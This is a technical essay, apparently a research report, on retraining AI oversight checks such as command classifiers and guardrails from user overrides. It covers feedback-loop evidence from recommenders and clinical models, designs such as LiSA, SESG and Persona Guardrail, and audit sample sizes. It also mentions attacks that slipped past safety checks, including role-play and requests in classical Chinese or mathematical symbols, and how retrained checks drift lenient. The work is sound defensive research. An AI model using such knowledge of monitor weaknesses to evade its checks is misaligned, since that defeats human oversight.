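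Low measured error is weak evidence that such a loop is working well. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, showed that a model's errors can shrink towards zero when users follow its predictions closely and the results become its training data, because the model then fits data it helped create. Under other conditions, the same process amplifies errors. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

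### Separate limits on misses and false blocks

The halving algorithm treats misses and false blocks alike. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on the two for a verifier that checks a language model's reasoning step by step. Misses correspond to what the paper terms soundness mistakes (accepting a faulty step), and false blocks to completeness mistakes (rejecting a correct one).

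A verifier that starts with $N$ rules and follows the majority of those remaining makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a faulty step has to reject any step that even one remaining rule rejects. Each mistake may then eliminate only one rule, so the verifier can make up to $N-1$ mistakes. With 1,024 rules, the maximum is 1,023 mistakes instead of ten.

Allowing a verifier to miss a few faulty steps can greatly reduce its total mistakes. By Balcan and colleagues' formula, a verifier with 1,024 rules can make at most 44 mistakes in total if it may miss one faulty step, and at most 18 if it may miss two. The reduction is larger for some sets of rules. In the set they used to prove the worst case, allowing one miss reduces the total from $N-1$ to one.

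They also showed that such a verifier can improve a weak generator. If a problem takes ten steps and the generator gets each step right half the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the generator has up to ten attempts at each, this rises to 99%. A learned verifier can let wrong solutions through, at a rate that depends on its limit for misses. When the verifier rejects every attempt at a step, the system answers "I don't know".

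One of their results supports learning from deployment. They compared a verifier that trains on its own interactions with the generator with one that trains on records of a perfect verifier at work. If a learned verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, the generator may respond with an unusual, faulty one. A perfect verifier never makes this mistake, so its records contain no such steps. For some sets of rules, a verifier trained only on those records misses far more faulty steps than one trained on its own interactions, or else blocks many correct ones.

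These guarantees require a trusted source of labels, such as a human expert who is always right, and a set of rules that includes a perfect verifier. The generator can respond to the verifier's feedback, but its weights stay fixed. Balcan and colleagues leave open the cases where human feedback is noisy or the set contains no perfect verifier.

### Which assumptions fail for overrides

| Assumption | Does it hold when a check retrains on overrides? |
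|---|---|
| Every label is correct | No. Many overrides of dangerous blocks are wrong, and they mostly err towards leniency. |
| A label follows every verdict | No. Allowed commands get no override, and neither do blocks that users accept. |
| One available rule is always right | Often not. The fact that justifies an override may be missing from the log. |
| The data react only weakly to the check | Unknown. Developers would have to measure the reaction. |
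| Human labels cover a representative sample | No. The check's own blocks determine which cases users see. |
| The generator stays fixed | Only if the developer retrains the check alone. |

Missing labels are the easier failure to fix. Results on apple tasting show that a check can still learn from one-sided labels, with a known increase in mistakes. But overrides provide less information than apple tasting assumes, because when nobody overrides a block, the block might be correct or the user may have given up. Blocking some commands as a test would also interrupt harmless work, whereas reviewing a sample of allowed commands reveals the same misses without blocking anything.

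Whether a perfect rule exists depends partly on what the developer logs. If the log omits the reasons for overrides, two identical entries can need different verdicts, and any rule will get one of them wrong.

Labeling errors that mostly go in one direction are harder to deal with, because more overrides of the same kind only raise the check's confidence in the wrong verdict.

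## Evidence from recommenders, clinical models and code checkers

Recommenders, clinical risk models and code-analysis tools have all learned from data they helped to shape. Retraining improved some and made others worse. The clearest difference between the two groups is whether the system's predictions had changed the labels it later learned from.

Much of this evidence comes from simulations. Researchers can run a simulated system with and without a feedback loop, but they must assume how people would respond to it. Field measurements include real people's responses but leave more doubt about what caused them.

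### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

A recommender system chooses which films, products or videos to show each person. It then retrains on what people watched or bought, which depended partly on what it had shown them.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 users. Each user had a fixed enjoyment of every item, hidden from the recommenders. Some recommenders trained once, while others retrained in each of 90 rounds. The paper scored the similarity of two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who each watched ten films, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33.

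Some similarity is desirable, because people with similar tastes should choose similar things, so the study compared each similarity score with the score under perfect recommendations. After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too alike, but the effect soon faded. With repeated training, the excess similarity kept growing without making users' choices any more enjoyable. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

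In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) began a simulation with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender suggested films, simulated users picked some of them, and the new ratings were added to the training data. The average popularity of the suggested films rose with all three recommenders they tested. The share of the catalogue suggested to at least one user also shrank, most clearly for a recommender that initially had broad coverage.

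The arithmetic of averages explains the rise in popularity. If the suggested films are more popular than the average film in the data by an amount $\theta$, adding $K$ new ratings to $|D|$ existing ones raises the average by

$$\frac{K\theta}{|D| + K}$$

With a million existing ratings and 60,000 new ones, the average rises by about 6% of $\theta$. The next recommender learns from this higher average, and if it also favours popular films, the average rises again.

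Women supplied a quarter of the original ratings, and their recorded preferences changed more than men's. These preferences moved towards the population average, which mostly reflected men's ratings, even though the simulation did not change anyone's underlying taste. A check that learns from everyone's overrides could similarly stop reflecting the norms of a small group, such as hospital staff who share an agent with thousands of software developers.

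Researchers disagree about whether the loop narrows each person's choices. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), simulated shoppers each bought a wider range of products, but total demand became concentrated on fewer products. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the variety in each person's choices fell over time with every recommender and dataset tested. The results may differ partly because the papers make different comparisons, since the second separates the effect of relying more on recommendations from the effect of further rounds of the loop.

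### How far a recommender resembles a check

Unlike an oversight check, a recommender ranks things people might like, usually with no right answer to compare against, and a bad suggestion rarely does much damage. The simulated recommenders also drifted differently, concentrating on fewer items, whereas a check that learns from overrides tends to let more through.

Recommenders are comparable to oversight checks only in how they get their data. A recommender gets few reactions to items it rarely shows, so its decisions, like a check's, determine which of its mistakes people can correct. Recommender studies are therefore useful for finding ways to obtain the missing labels, but not for predicting how lenient a check will become.

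The same problem affects testing. Chaney and colleagues point out that test data collected from a live recommender favour new recommenders that resemble it. Cases logged under an old check could likewise favour a new check that makes similar decisions.

### Reweighting and exploration

One possible repair is to give some of the data more weight. In a preliminary test with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting could make users' choices both more enjoyable and less alike. A common method divides each choice by the probability that the system showed the item, so a choice counts as 1.25 if 80% of users saw the item and as 10 if 10% did. Reweighting can't help with items that nobody saw, or with commands that a check never blocks.

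Another repair is exploration, or deliberately showing people items the system would normally leave out. A field test on the shopping platform Taobao suggests that how these items are chosen matters. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a system that collects items the ranking model scored highly but never showed. The system increased the number of new categories users discovered by 3.47%, and users watched 2.62% more videos to the end. Replacing these items with random ones gave no significant benefit.

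Random exploration may still be worthwhile for a check, because a developer who samples allowed commands wants to find the check's mistakes. Taobao wanted users to find things they liked, and the model's scores helped with that. Choosing the commands that the check scored as riskiest would reveal many borderline errors, but would miss a dangerous command that the check rated safe with high confidence. A random sample can include both kinds of error, although most of its commands will be harmless.

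A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform shows how much a system can learn from cases it normally leaves out. To discourage late-night viewing, the platform, which had over 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping for each user once they had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the users with raised scores received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

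Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead of falling, and overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. The campaign produced the missing responses to such videos, and later recommendations included more celebrity content.

Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased viewing. It is weaker evidence that retraining made the increase last, since some viewers may have looked for more celebrity videos themselves, but the changes in the platform's recommendations fit the retraining explanation.

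Whether the recommender improved depends on the goal. It probably became better at predicting what people would watch, but the campaign was meant to help them sleep.

Slow feedback is a further problem for both kinds of system. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a field test of a recommender for newly released shows, which aimed to increase users' activity over the following 60 days. Waiting 60 days for each result would leave little data on a new show, so the recommender also learned from early signs of lasting interest. It then less often recommended the shows that turned out to have the least lasting appeal. A check might use an early sign such as a user restoring a deleted branch, but the developer would first need evidence that the sign predicts real harm.

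### When a false alarm becomes a label

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this using a model that predicted which patients would die, with records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors switch from treatment to palliative care, which only relieves symptoms. The patient then dies, so the false alarm appears in the records as a correct prediction.

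If 100 of 1,000 patients would die in any case and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, it raises 180 false alarms. If doctors follow all of them and the patients die, the next training set contains 280 deaths, 64% of them caused by the model's mistakes. The simulation started with similar rates. Adam and colleagues created the loop by changing labels in old records, so the study shows what would happen if doctors followed false alarms but doesn't measure how often they do.

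The simulation compared a model trained on the earliest records and never updated with one retrained every year. The retrained model performed better without the loop but worse with it. The harm therefore came from unsound labels rather than from retraining itself, which helped when the labels were sound.

In one test, AUC stayed about the same while the share of survivors wrongly flagged kept rising. AUC measures how reliably the model ranks patients who died above survivors. If every patient's risk score rises by a similar amount, their order stays the same, but more of them cross the threshold for a warning.

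Doctors who ignored some predictions slowed the rise in false alarms. Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model less when it raised more false alarms on the original training data. This helped with one type of model but not another. The second model's threshold had risen during retraining, so it raised fewer false alarms on the old data. The simulated doctors therefore trusted it more, even though it was getting worse on new patients.

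Discarding every new case the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which a real hospital couldn't identify. But discarding flagged cases improved the model on these records even without a feedback loop, so the remedy may not work as well elsewhere.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used a second set of simulations to examine what speeds up this process, which they called error amplification. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. The threshold that initially best balanced false alarms against missed deaths had a false-alarm rate of 19%. A stricter threshold with a rate of 9% gave better results in most later years.

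People's corrections also helped. The model deteriorated less when a random half of the false alarms were kept out of the labels than when a higher threshold halved the number of false alarms. The random corrections removed some of the model's most confident errors, while the higher threshold removed only borderline ones. Real reviewers don't correct errors at random, and they may be least likely to challenge a confident prediction.

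Retraining frequency made no significant difference if the model kept all its old data. If it used only recent cases, frequent retraining did more damage because false labels soon made up a larger share of the data. When the initial false-alarm rate was 20%, larger neural networks also learned the false labels more readily than logistic regression did.

False labels of this kind are hard to find afterwards. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the automatic methods tested identified them better than chance. Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, which records its predictions without showing them to doctors, but such a trial can't reveal error amplification because nobody acts on the predictions.

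A check could amplify its errors in either direction, depending on how the developer labels cases that nobody corrects. If the developer labels every block that users accept as "block", a false block trains the check to repeat the mistake whenever the user gives up. Labelling every unreported command "allow" trains the check to repeat its misses, just as it could have trained Gmail's filter to keep missing unreported spam.

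### When a correct warning removes its own evidence

Retraining can also fail because people acted on correct predictions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses flu vaccination as an example. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, so fewer people fall ill. A model retrained on the results could then predict a risk so low that vaccination seems unnecessary.

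Another of their examples is a drug that makes emergency hospital admission more likely. Some invented numbers show how the error arises. Suppose patients have a 30% risk of admission if they stay on the drug and a 10% risk if they stop. The first model correctly gives patients on the drug a risk of 30%, so doctors take 80% of them off it. The training data still list all these patients as taking the drug, because the model recorded their details before the doctors acted. Their average risk is now

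$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 14\%$$

The retrained model therefore gives a risk of 14%, less than half the true risk of staying on the drug. If doctors stop the drug only when the score is above 20%, they now leave everyone on it. Admissions return to 30%, the next model gives a risk of 30% again, and the scores keep alternating between 30% and 14%.

A more gradual response can let the scores settle. If the share of patients that doctors take off the drug is always twice the risk score, successive models give scores of 30%, 18%, 22.8% and 20.9%, approaching 21.4%. The final score correctly predicts how many patients will need admission, given how doctors respond to it. But a doctor who took it as the risk of staying on the drug would still underestimate that risk. Perdomo and colleagues call this problem performative prediction.

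Liley and colleagues proved that scores can settle or alternate in a more general model too. They also showed that a better method of fitting the data can produce a model that performs worse in use. They consider simple retraining appropriate when nobody acts on the score, for example when doctors use it only to tell patients what to expect. Otherwise, a hospital could leave a random group of patients without scores and learn from their outcomes. Those patients would lose any benefit of the score, which is an ethical drawback.

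A check would face this problem if the developer labelled commands by the harm that followed. Suppose the check blocks most bulk branch deletions. Few proposed deletions then lead to lost work, so a model trained on those outcomes could learn to classify bulk deletions as safe. Overrides avoid this error because they record a person's decision instead of the outcome, but they have the other weaknesses already described.

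Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a larger simulation in which Akhil Vaid and colleagues tested the effect using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. They studied models that help doctors prevent deaths and kidney injury. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the retrained model raised more false alarms.

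One model could also spoil the data for another. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model for acute kidney injury. When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Treatment that prevents one outcome may also prevent another, which changes the patterns the second model relies on.

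Developers who use several checks could have a similar problem. If a malware scanner removes dangerous scripts before they run, a command check trained on recorded damage will have fewer examples of harmful scripts to learn from. The command check might then become too lenient, and the developer would discover this only after changing or removing the scanner.

Vaid and colleagues argue that predictive models need regular maintenance, and Mount Sinai notes that retraining can help at first as conditions change. The researchers want hospitals to track which patients the predictions affected, so that developers know which records may be unsuitable for training.

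### Why retraining helped in emergency triage

A more recent simulation found a clear benefit from retraining. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, built a model that uses triage information to predict whether an emergency patient will need hospital admission. They trained it on 133,814 visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They left one version unchanged and retrained others every three or six months on all the data available by then.

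| Version | Average AUROC | Average daily error in predicted admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.875 | 7.42 beds |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 4.02 beds |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 4.48 beds |

The small rise in AUROC (also called AUC) came with a much larger improvement in the forecast of how many beds the hospital would need. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six months.

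The result differs from those of Adam and Vaid because the predictions could not affect the labels. Williams and colleagues replayed old records, and no one at the hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit. Each new batch of data therefore contained independent labels that reflected real changes, such as the arrival of COVID-19 and a different mix of complaints. The unchanged model became stale, and retraining partly corrected this. This is good evidence for retraining on independent labels, but it doesn't show what would happen once staff used the predictions. If a forecast of free beds made doctors more willing to admit borderline patients, for instance, the model would influence its own labels.

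Even with retraining, the error in predicted admissions grew over the six years while AUROC improved. Williams and colleagues suggest that the large amount of old data may have left recent changes underrepresented. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, keeping old data protected the model from false labels. Developers may therefore have to choose between adapting quickly to real change and limiting the damage from bad labels.

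*Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* tested another intensive-care model, from the Netherlands, on stored patient records from a different hospital, covering 2011 to 2019. HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* reports that retraining and recalibrating the model significantly improved its predictions. The model had probably not influenced these patients' care, since its developers had built it with data from elsewhere.

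### Google's "Not useful" button

Google's Tricorder, which displays automatic warnings about proposed code changes, is closer to an oversight check than a recommender is. Sadowski and colleagues described it in *Tricorder: Building a Program Analysis Ecosystem* (2015) and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). Its warnings come from separate programs called analysers, which look for different kinds of problem. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and code reviewers can click "Please fix".

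The people who wrote an analyser can use the complaints from these clicks to improve it, and the Tricorder team can switch it off if developers keep rejecting its warnings. The clicks don't automatically retrain a model. Google's guideline is that fewer than 10% of an analyser's warnings should be "effective false positives", meaning warnings on which developers take no positive action.

Google adopted this approach after developers lost confidence in an earlier tool that gave too many unhelpful warnings. Tricorder became part of everyday code review, and Sadowski and colleagues consider feedback from developers important to its success. This evidence comes from field experience at a large company, not from a controlled test of the button's effect.

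The clicks measure whether developers accept a warning, not whether it is correct. Suppose one analyser produces 100 warnings about possible security flaws, of which ten are real and serious. Another produces 100 warnings about untidy code, and developers accept 98. Under the 10% guideline, Google would keep the second analyser and probably switch off the first, even though the first could prevent much more harm. Once it is off, it generates no more click data, and clicks never record bugs that no analyser reported.

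For optional warnings, this may be a sensible trade-off, because a correct warning achieves nothing if developers ignore it. A check that blocks commands can prevent harm even when the user disagrees, so removing its unpopular blocks could do more harm. Tricorder has one safeguard that automatic retraining lacks, because a person decides whether to change or remove each analyser and the developer can therefore see exactly what has changed.

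The main results differ in both the kind of evidence and the source of the labels.

| System and evidence | Source of labels | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders, simulation by Chaney and colleagues | Choices influenced by recommendations | Users became more alike without enjoying their choices more | The system learned from choices it had shaped |
| Short-video platform, field experiment by Luo and colleagues | Responses to videos the platform had promoted | Viewing rose and stayed higher for weeks | The campaign probably revealed interests that the recommender had missed |
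| Intensive-care model, 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues | Deaths, including some that followed false alarms | False alarms increased | The model's errors became labels |
| Intensive-care models, simulation by Vaid and colleagues | Outcomes after doctors acted on predictions | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining | Preventing harm changed the link between symptoms and outcomes |
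| Emergency triage, simulation by Williams and colleagues | Admissions decided without the model | AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.893 | The labels were independent of the predictions |
| Tricorder, field experience at Google | Developers' clicks on warnings | Developers accepted the tool, but the effect on missed bugs is unknown | Clicks reveal unwelcome warnings, not missing ones |

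## Ways to retrain a check safely and test the result

A developer can make retraining safer by limiting what any one correction can change, and by testing each new version on cases that the corrections didn't influence. LiSA, from researchers at Google, stores corrections as separate rules and leaves the check itself unchanged. Sangfor's retraining loop, SESG, changes the check's weights. Uber's Persona Guardrail changes a written policy that the check reads.

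### Storing corrections as rules

At the end of each day, LiSA uses a language model to turn newly reported mistakes into a few broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". For example, a rule might allow people in confidential jobs to share public information. When a similar case comes up, LiSA adds the rule to the check's instructions, but only if enough evidence supports it.

To measure the evidence, Kim and colleagues count the reports that support a rule ($s$) and those that contradict it ($c$). They start by treating every possible accuracy for the rule, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The counts then narrow the range, and the rule's confidence score is a cautious estimate from the bottom of it:

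$$\text{Conf} = Q_{\delta}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)\big)$$

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is after the reports, and $Q_\delta$ is the point with a share $\delta$ of the distribution below it. With $\delta = 0.05$, the rule's true accuracy has a 95% probability of being above its score. If no report contradicts the rule, the score is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$.

| Supporting reports, none against | Confidence score |
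|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

The rule's plain success rate would be 100% in every row. LiSA's default threshold is 0.55, so a rule takes effect after five supporting reports and none against, or seven supporting and one against.

The threshold can differ for "allow" and "refuse" rules. A developer who worries more about misses than false blocks could require a score of 0.9 for "allow" rules, which takes 28 uncontradicted reports, and leave "refuse" rules at 0.55. Kim and colleagues offer this option but do not show that it controls the balance between the two errors. In their short simulations, most surviving rules soon had enough evidence to pass anyway.

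They tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, simulating five or ten days of use with 50 or 60 cases a day. Each method received reports only on its own mistakes. In some runs, a random 10% or 20% of the reports had the wrong label. The table shows the final F1 score on separate cases, averaged over the three benchmarks. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both misses and false blocks lower it.

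| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad rules with no evidence threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With accurate labels, removing LiSA's threshold barely changed its score. With 20% of labels wrong, removing the threshold lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854, and replacing the Beta bound with the plain success rate lowered it to 0.883. The threshold therefore mainly protects against wrong labels.

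But the wrong labels in this test were random, whereas overrides tend to err towards leniency. Suppose 100 users are each correctly blocked from running the same kind of dangerous command, and 86 override the block, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved such commands. The other 14 accept the block and report nothing, so the "allow" rule has 86 reports for it and none against, and scores 0.97. Using a lower bound doesn't correct for this bias, because it only guards against having too little evidence.

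LiSA also has narrower rules for similar cases with different labels. These rules have no threshold, so one report with each label is enough to create one, although LiSA shows the check how many reports support each rule. When labels were clean, these rules contributed more to accuracy than the threshold did, and the score fell to 0.931 without them. However, one false report could create a narrow exception, and capping reports per account wouldn't prevent that.

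### Retraining the weights

SESG changes every weight in Sangfor's check, so a correction can affect verdicts on any kind of request. Ming and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones.
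3. An automated reviewer tests the format and labels, and returns faulty examples for repair.
4. The deployed check judges each remaining example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the check got wrong at least once or was unsure about, and a sample of the easy ones.
5. SESG trains a new check, starting from the original base model, on the examples kept from this round and all earlier ones.
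6. It selects the new check for release if the F1 score, here out of 100, is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier one. A score below 90 on the new threat sends the round back to step 2. Anything in between gets a further stage of training.

People step in only to confirm the threat, which takes about two hours, and to take over if the system fails twice. A round lasts 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

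The paper follows six rounds between April and June 2026, each prompted by a threat that the deployed version had let through.

| Threat | Original check | After its own round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
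| Role-play attacks | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The check also improved on attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from published research and kept out of training. Its scores on these attacks rose from 71–82 to 92–97. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version did at least as well as the original on five and scored 0.2 points lower on the sixth. These results are good evidence that a developer can retrain a check's weights repeatedly without erasing what it learned earlier.

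Over those two months, 15 threats needed an update, and SESG closed 14 of them. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language for which the models couldn't write good training data. A threat counted as closed when the new version met SESG's own release standard, so the total doesn't measure how many harmful requests still got through in customers' traffic.

### When the old check chooses the new check's data

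In step 4, the deployed check helps choose the examples that will train its successor. It doesn't supply the labels, so this is less dangerous than retraining a judge on its own verdicts, but its selections can still distort the training set.

SESG can increase the share of examples with wrong labels. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 examples have wrong labels, and the deployed check judges all 80 correctly. Because the check disagrees with their labels, SESG counts them as difficult and keeps them all. If 2,400 examples remain after selection, the share with wrong labels rises from 2% to 3.3%. The label review in step 3 therefore matters more than it would if SESG kept examples at random.

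Selecting difficult examples can also unbalance the training data. The original check missed most requests for help with gambling, so its errors were mainly on harmful examples. Training only on the difficult examples gave an F1 score of 90.1, compared with 97.3 for the full set. SESG's method, which adds more easy examples from the class the check already handles well, reached 98.6 with 2,740 examples instead of 4,000.

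A threat that goes unnoticed does not trigger a round of retraining. Part of Sangfor's monitoring looks for clusters of requests that differ from the existing training data. It could miss a harmful request that resembles familiar harmless ones, and the check is also likely to let such a request through. Customer complaints and tests by Sangfor's staff may catch some of these requests.

The release rule also has a weakness. It compares each version only with the one before, so the score on an old threat could in principle fall by 30 points over six rounds without any round breaking the five-point limit. Nothing like this happened in the published rounds. Comparing each new version's score with the best earlier score would prevent this.

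### Changing a written policy

Uber's Persona Guardrail checks users' requests to customer-facing agents and the agents' final replies. The check is a language model that reads lists of what a particular agent may do and what it must refuse. Uber updates the check mainly by revising these lists, and leaves the model's weights alone (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, *Persona Guardrail*, 2026).

Reviewed errors, new attacks and new product features can prompt Uber to revise its policy, but none changes the active policy automatically. Uber first divides its examples into a pool for finding problems and separate pools for testing. It keeps near-duplicates and variants of the same attack in the same pool, so that a test doesn't contain copies of the cases that prompted the change. It also limits how many examples can come from one source.

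A program then groups the errors in the first pool and drafts new wording. The program can't edit the labels, approve its own draft or change the policy in use. If it could edit labels, it could make a bad draft score well by relabelling the draft's mistakes as correct. The draft must pass tests for misses, false blocks, reliability and speed, and a person independent of the proposal must approve it.

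Pal and colleagues also measured the effect of better wording on their own benchmark. With only a general description of each agent, the check approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A list of permitted tasks reduced this to 9.9%, and one revision of that list reduced it to 4.7%. The false-block rate stayed between 3.6% and 3.7%. The revision drew on errors the check had made on the same benchmark, so the drop from 9.9% to 4.7% could overstate the improvement on new cases. They report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production.

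A reviewer can compare two versions of a written policy line by line but may not foresee how even a small edit will change the verdicts, because a language model still has to interpret the wording. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to the revised list of permitted ones, misses fell but false blocks more than doubled, to 8.2%.

Persona Guardrail doesn't inspect the steps an agent takes between the request and the reply. In the branch deletion example, it would check "clean up old branches" and the agent's final message, but not the command. A developer could apply the same update process to a check that inspects commands.

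### Rules that approvals cannot loosen

Some actions are dangerous enough that no number of approvals should make the check more lenient towards them. Anthropic puts sending code or secrets outside the user's environment in a "hard deny" category, which its classifier is designed never to approve. An organisation's administrators can add their own rules to this category, such as a ban on deleting any shared branch that contains unmerged work. A user who wants to take such an action has to run the command themselves or leave the mode in which the classifier operates.

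A hard-deny rule keeps its wording however often users object, but it works only when the check recognises the forbidden action. If retraining on overrides made the check worse at recognising deletions inside scripts, those deletions would go through despite the rule. Developers therefore also need to test hard-deny rules after every update. Hard-deny rules also permanently block some legitimate actions, which could push users into a mode with no check, so the rules suit a short list of severe harms.

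| Design | What a correction can change | What must happen first | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | Rules added to the check's instructions | Enough supporting reports, for broad rules | Reports that err in the same direction |
| SESG | Any of the check's weights | Staff confirm the threat, and the new version passes automatic tests | Changes on cases that the tests don't cover |
| Persona Guardrail | The wording of the policy | Separate tests, human approval and a gradual release | Reviewers' mistakes and unexpected readings of new wording |
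| Hard-deny rules | Nothing | A person edits the settings | The check fails to recognise the action |

A developer can combine these designs. A command check could use a few hard-deny rules, a written policy for most decisions, and occasional retraining for attacks that the policy's wording can't capture.

### Comparing versions on fixed cases

The first test of any update is to run the old and new versions of the check on the same fixed probe set of labelled cases. For a coding agent, the set might pair a vague request to clean up branches with a request that lists the shared branches by name. The vague request doesn't justify a bulk deletion on the shared server, so the check should block the deletion in that case and allow it when the branches are named.

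Testing a retrained check takes more than an average score, because an update can fix some cases and break others. In Apollo Research's test of Anthropic's strengthened classifier, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the test attacks and the ones Apollo had shared earlier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

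For 1,000 attacks and a starting miss rate of 12%, those proportions would mean that the update fixed 60 misses and created 18 new ones, reducing the total from 120 to 78. But if all 18 new misses were deletions of production data, the developer might still refuse to release the update. Reading the new misses is quick and shows whether they have something in common.

Repeated testing on the same set gradually makes the results less trustworthy. Suppose 20 candidate updates each have a true miss rate of 5% and are tested on the same 1,000 attacks. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will appear to miss only about 3.7% by chance. Uber reduces this problem by requiring each candidate to pass on three collections: clear cases that should never change, difficult attacks, and a sample from live traffic. A developer could also keep one set back for the final decision.

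### How many passed outputs to audit

A probe set contains only the kinds of cases somebody thought to include. To find other misses, a developer has to audit a random sample of the outputs the check passed in real use.

Suppose 1% of passed outputs are misses, and the developer wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2%. An audit of 100 outputs would find about one miss at the old rate and two at the new one, and that difference could easily be due to chance. With 900 outputs, the expected number rises from nine to 18, and the developer can investigate whenever an audit finds 15 or more. The chance of finding that many is about 4% if the true rate is still 1%, and about 79% if it has doubled.

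So the developer needs to audit about 900 outputs, assuming that the old rate is known to be 1%. If the developer has to measure both versions, each needs a sample of about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new miss rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With rates of 1% and 2%, $n$ is about 1,830, or 3,660 audits in total.

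Rarer misses need much larger audits.

| Rise in misses | Audits needed if the old rate is known |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 900 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 9,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 90,000 |

If a developer audits 300 outputs and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

These calculations assume that auditors recognise every miss. If they recognise only half, the developer needs about 1,800 audits to detect the first rise in the table. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the developer would need about 6,600. Auditors who have time and can see a command's effects will probably catch many more misses than people clicking through prompts, but the developer should measure their catch rate by adding known misses to the sample.

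The number of audits depends on the traffic. Auditing one in 16 passed outputs, the rate that worked for an image generator, would give 900 audits from 14,400 outputs. Random audits find the rarest and most severe harms too slowly, so for those the developer has to rely more on deliberate attacks and hard-deny rules.

### Getting labels from outside the loop

Audits need independent labels, but experts can't review every case. Uber uses a stronger language model to label production examples. The model sees the agent's policy and the conversation but not the check's verdict, so the verdict can't influence its label. When the label and the verdict differ, an independent review decides which is right. Uber also reviews a sample of cases where they agree.

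Outputs that both the check and the judge accepted also need review, because the two may share blind spots. Suppose a check passes 10,000 outputs, including 100 it should have flagged, and the judge spots 50 of those. Reviewing every disagreement would reveal only those 50, suggesting a miss rate of 0.5%. The other 50 are among the roughly 9,950 outputs that both accepted. A random review of 900 of these would find about four or five misses, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to suggest that the true rate is higher than 0.5%.

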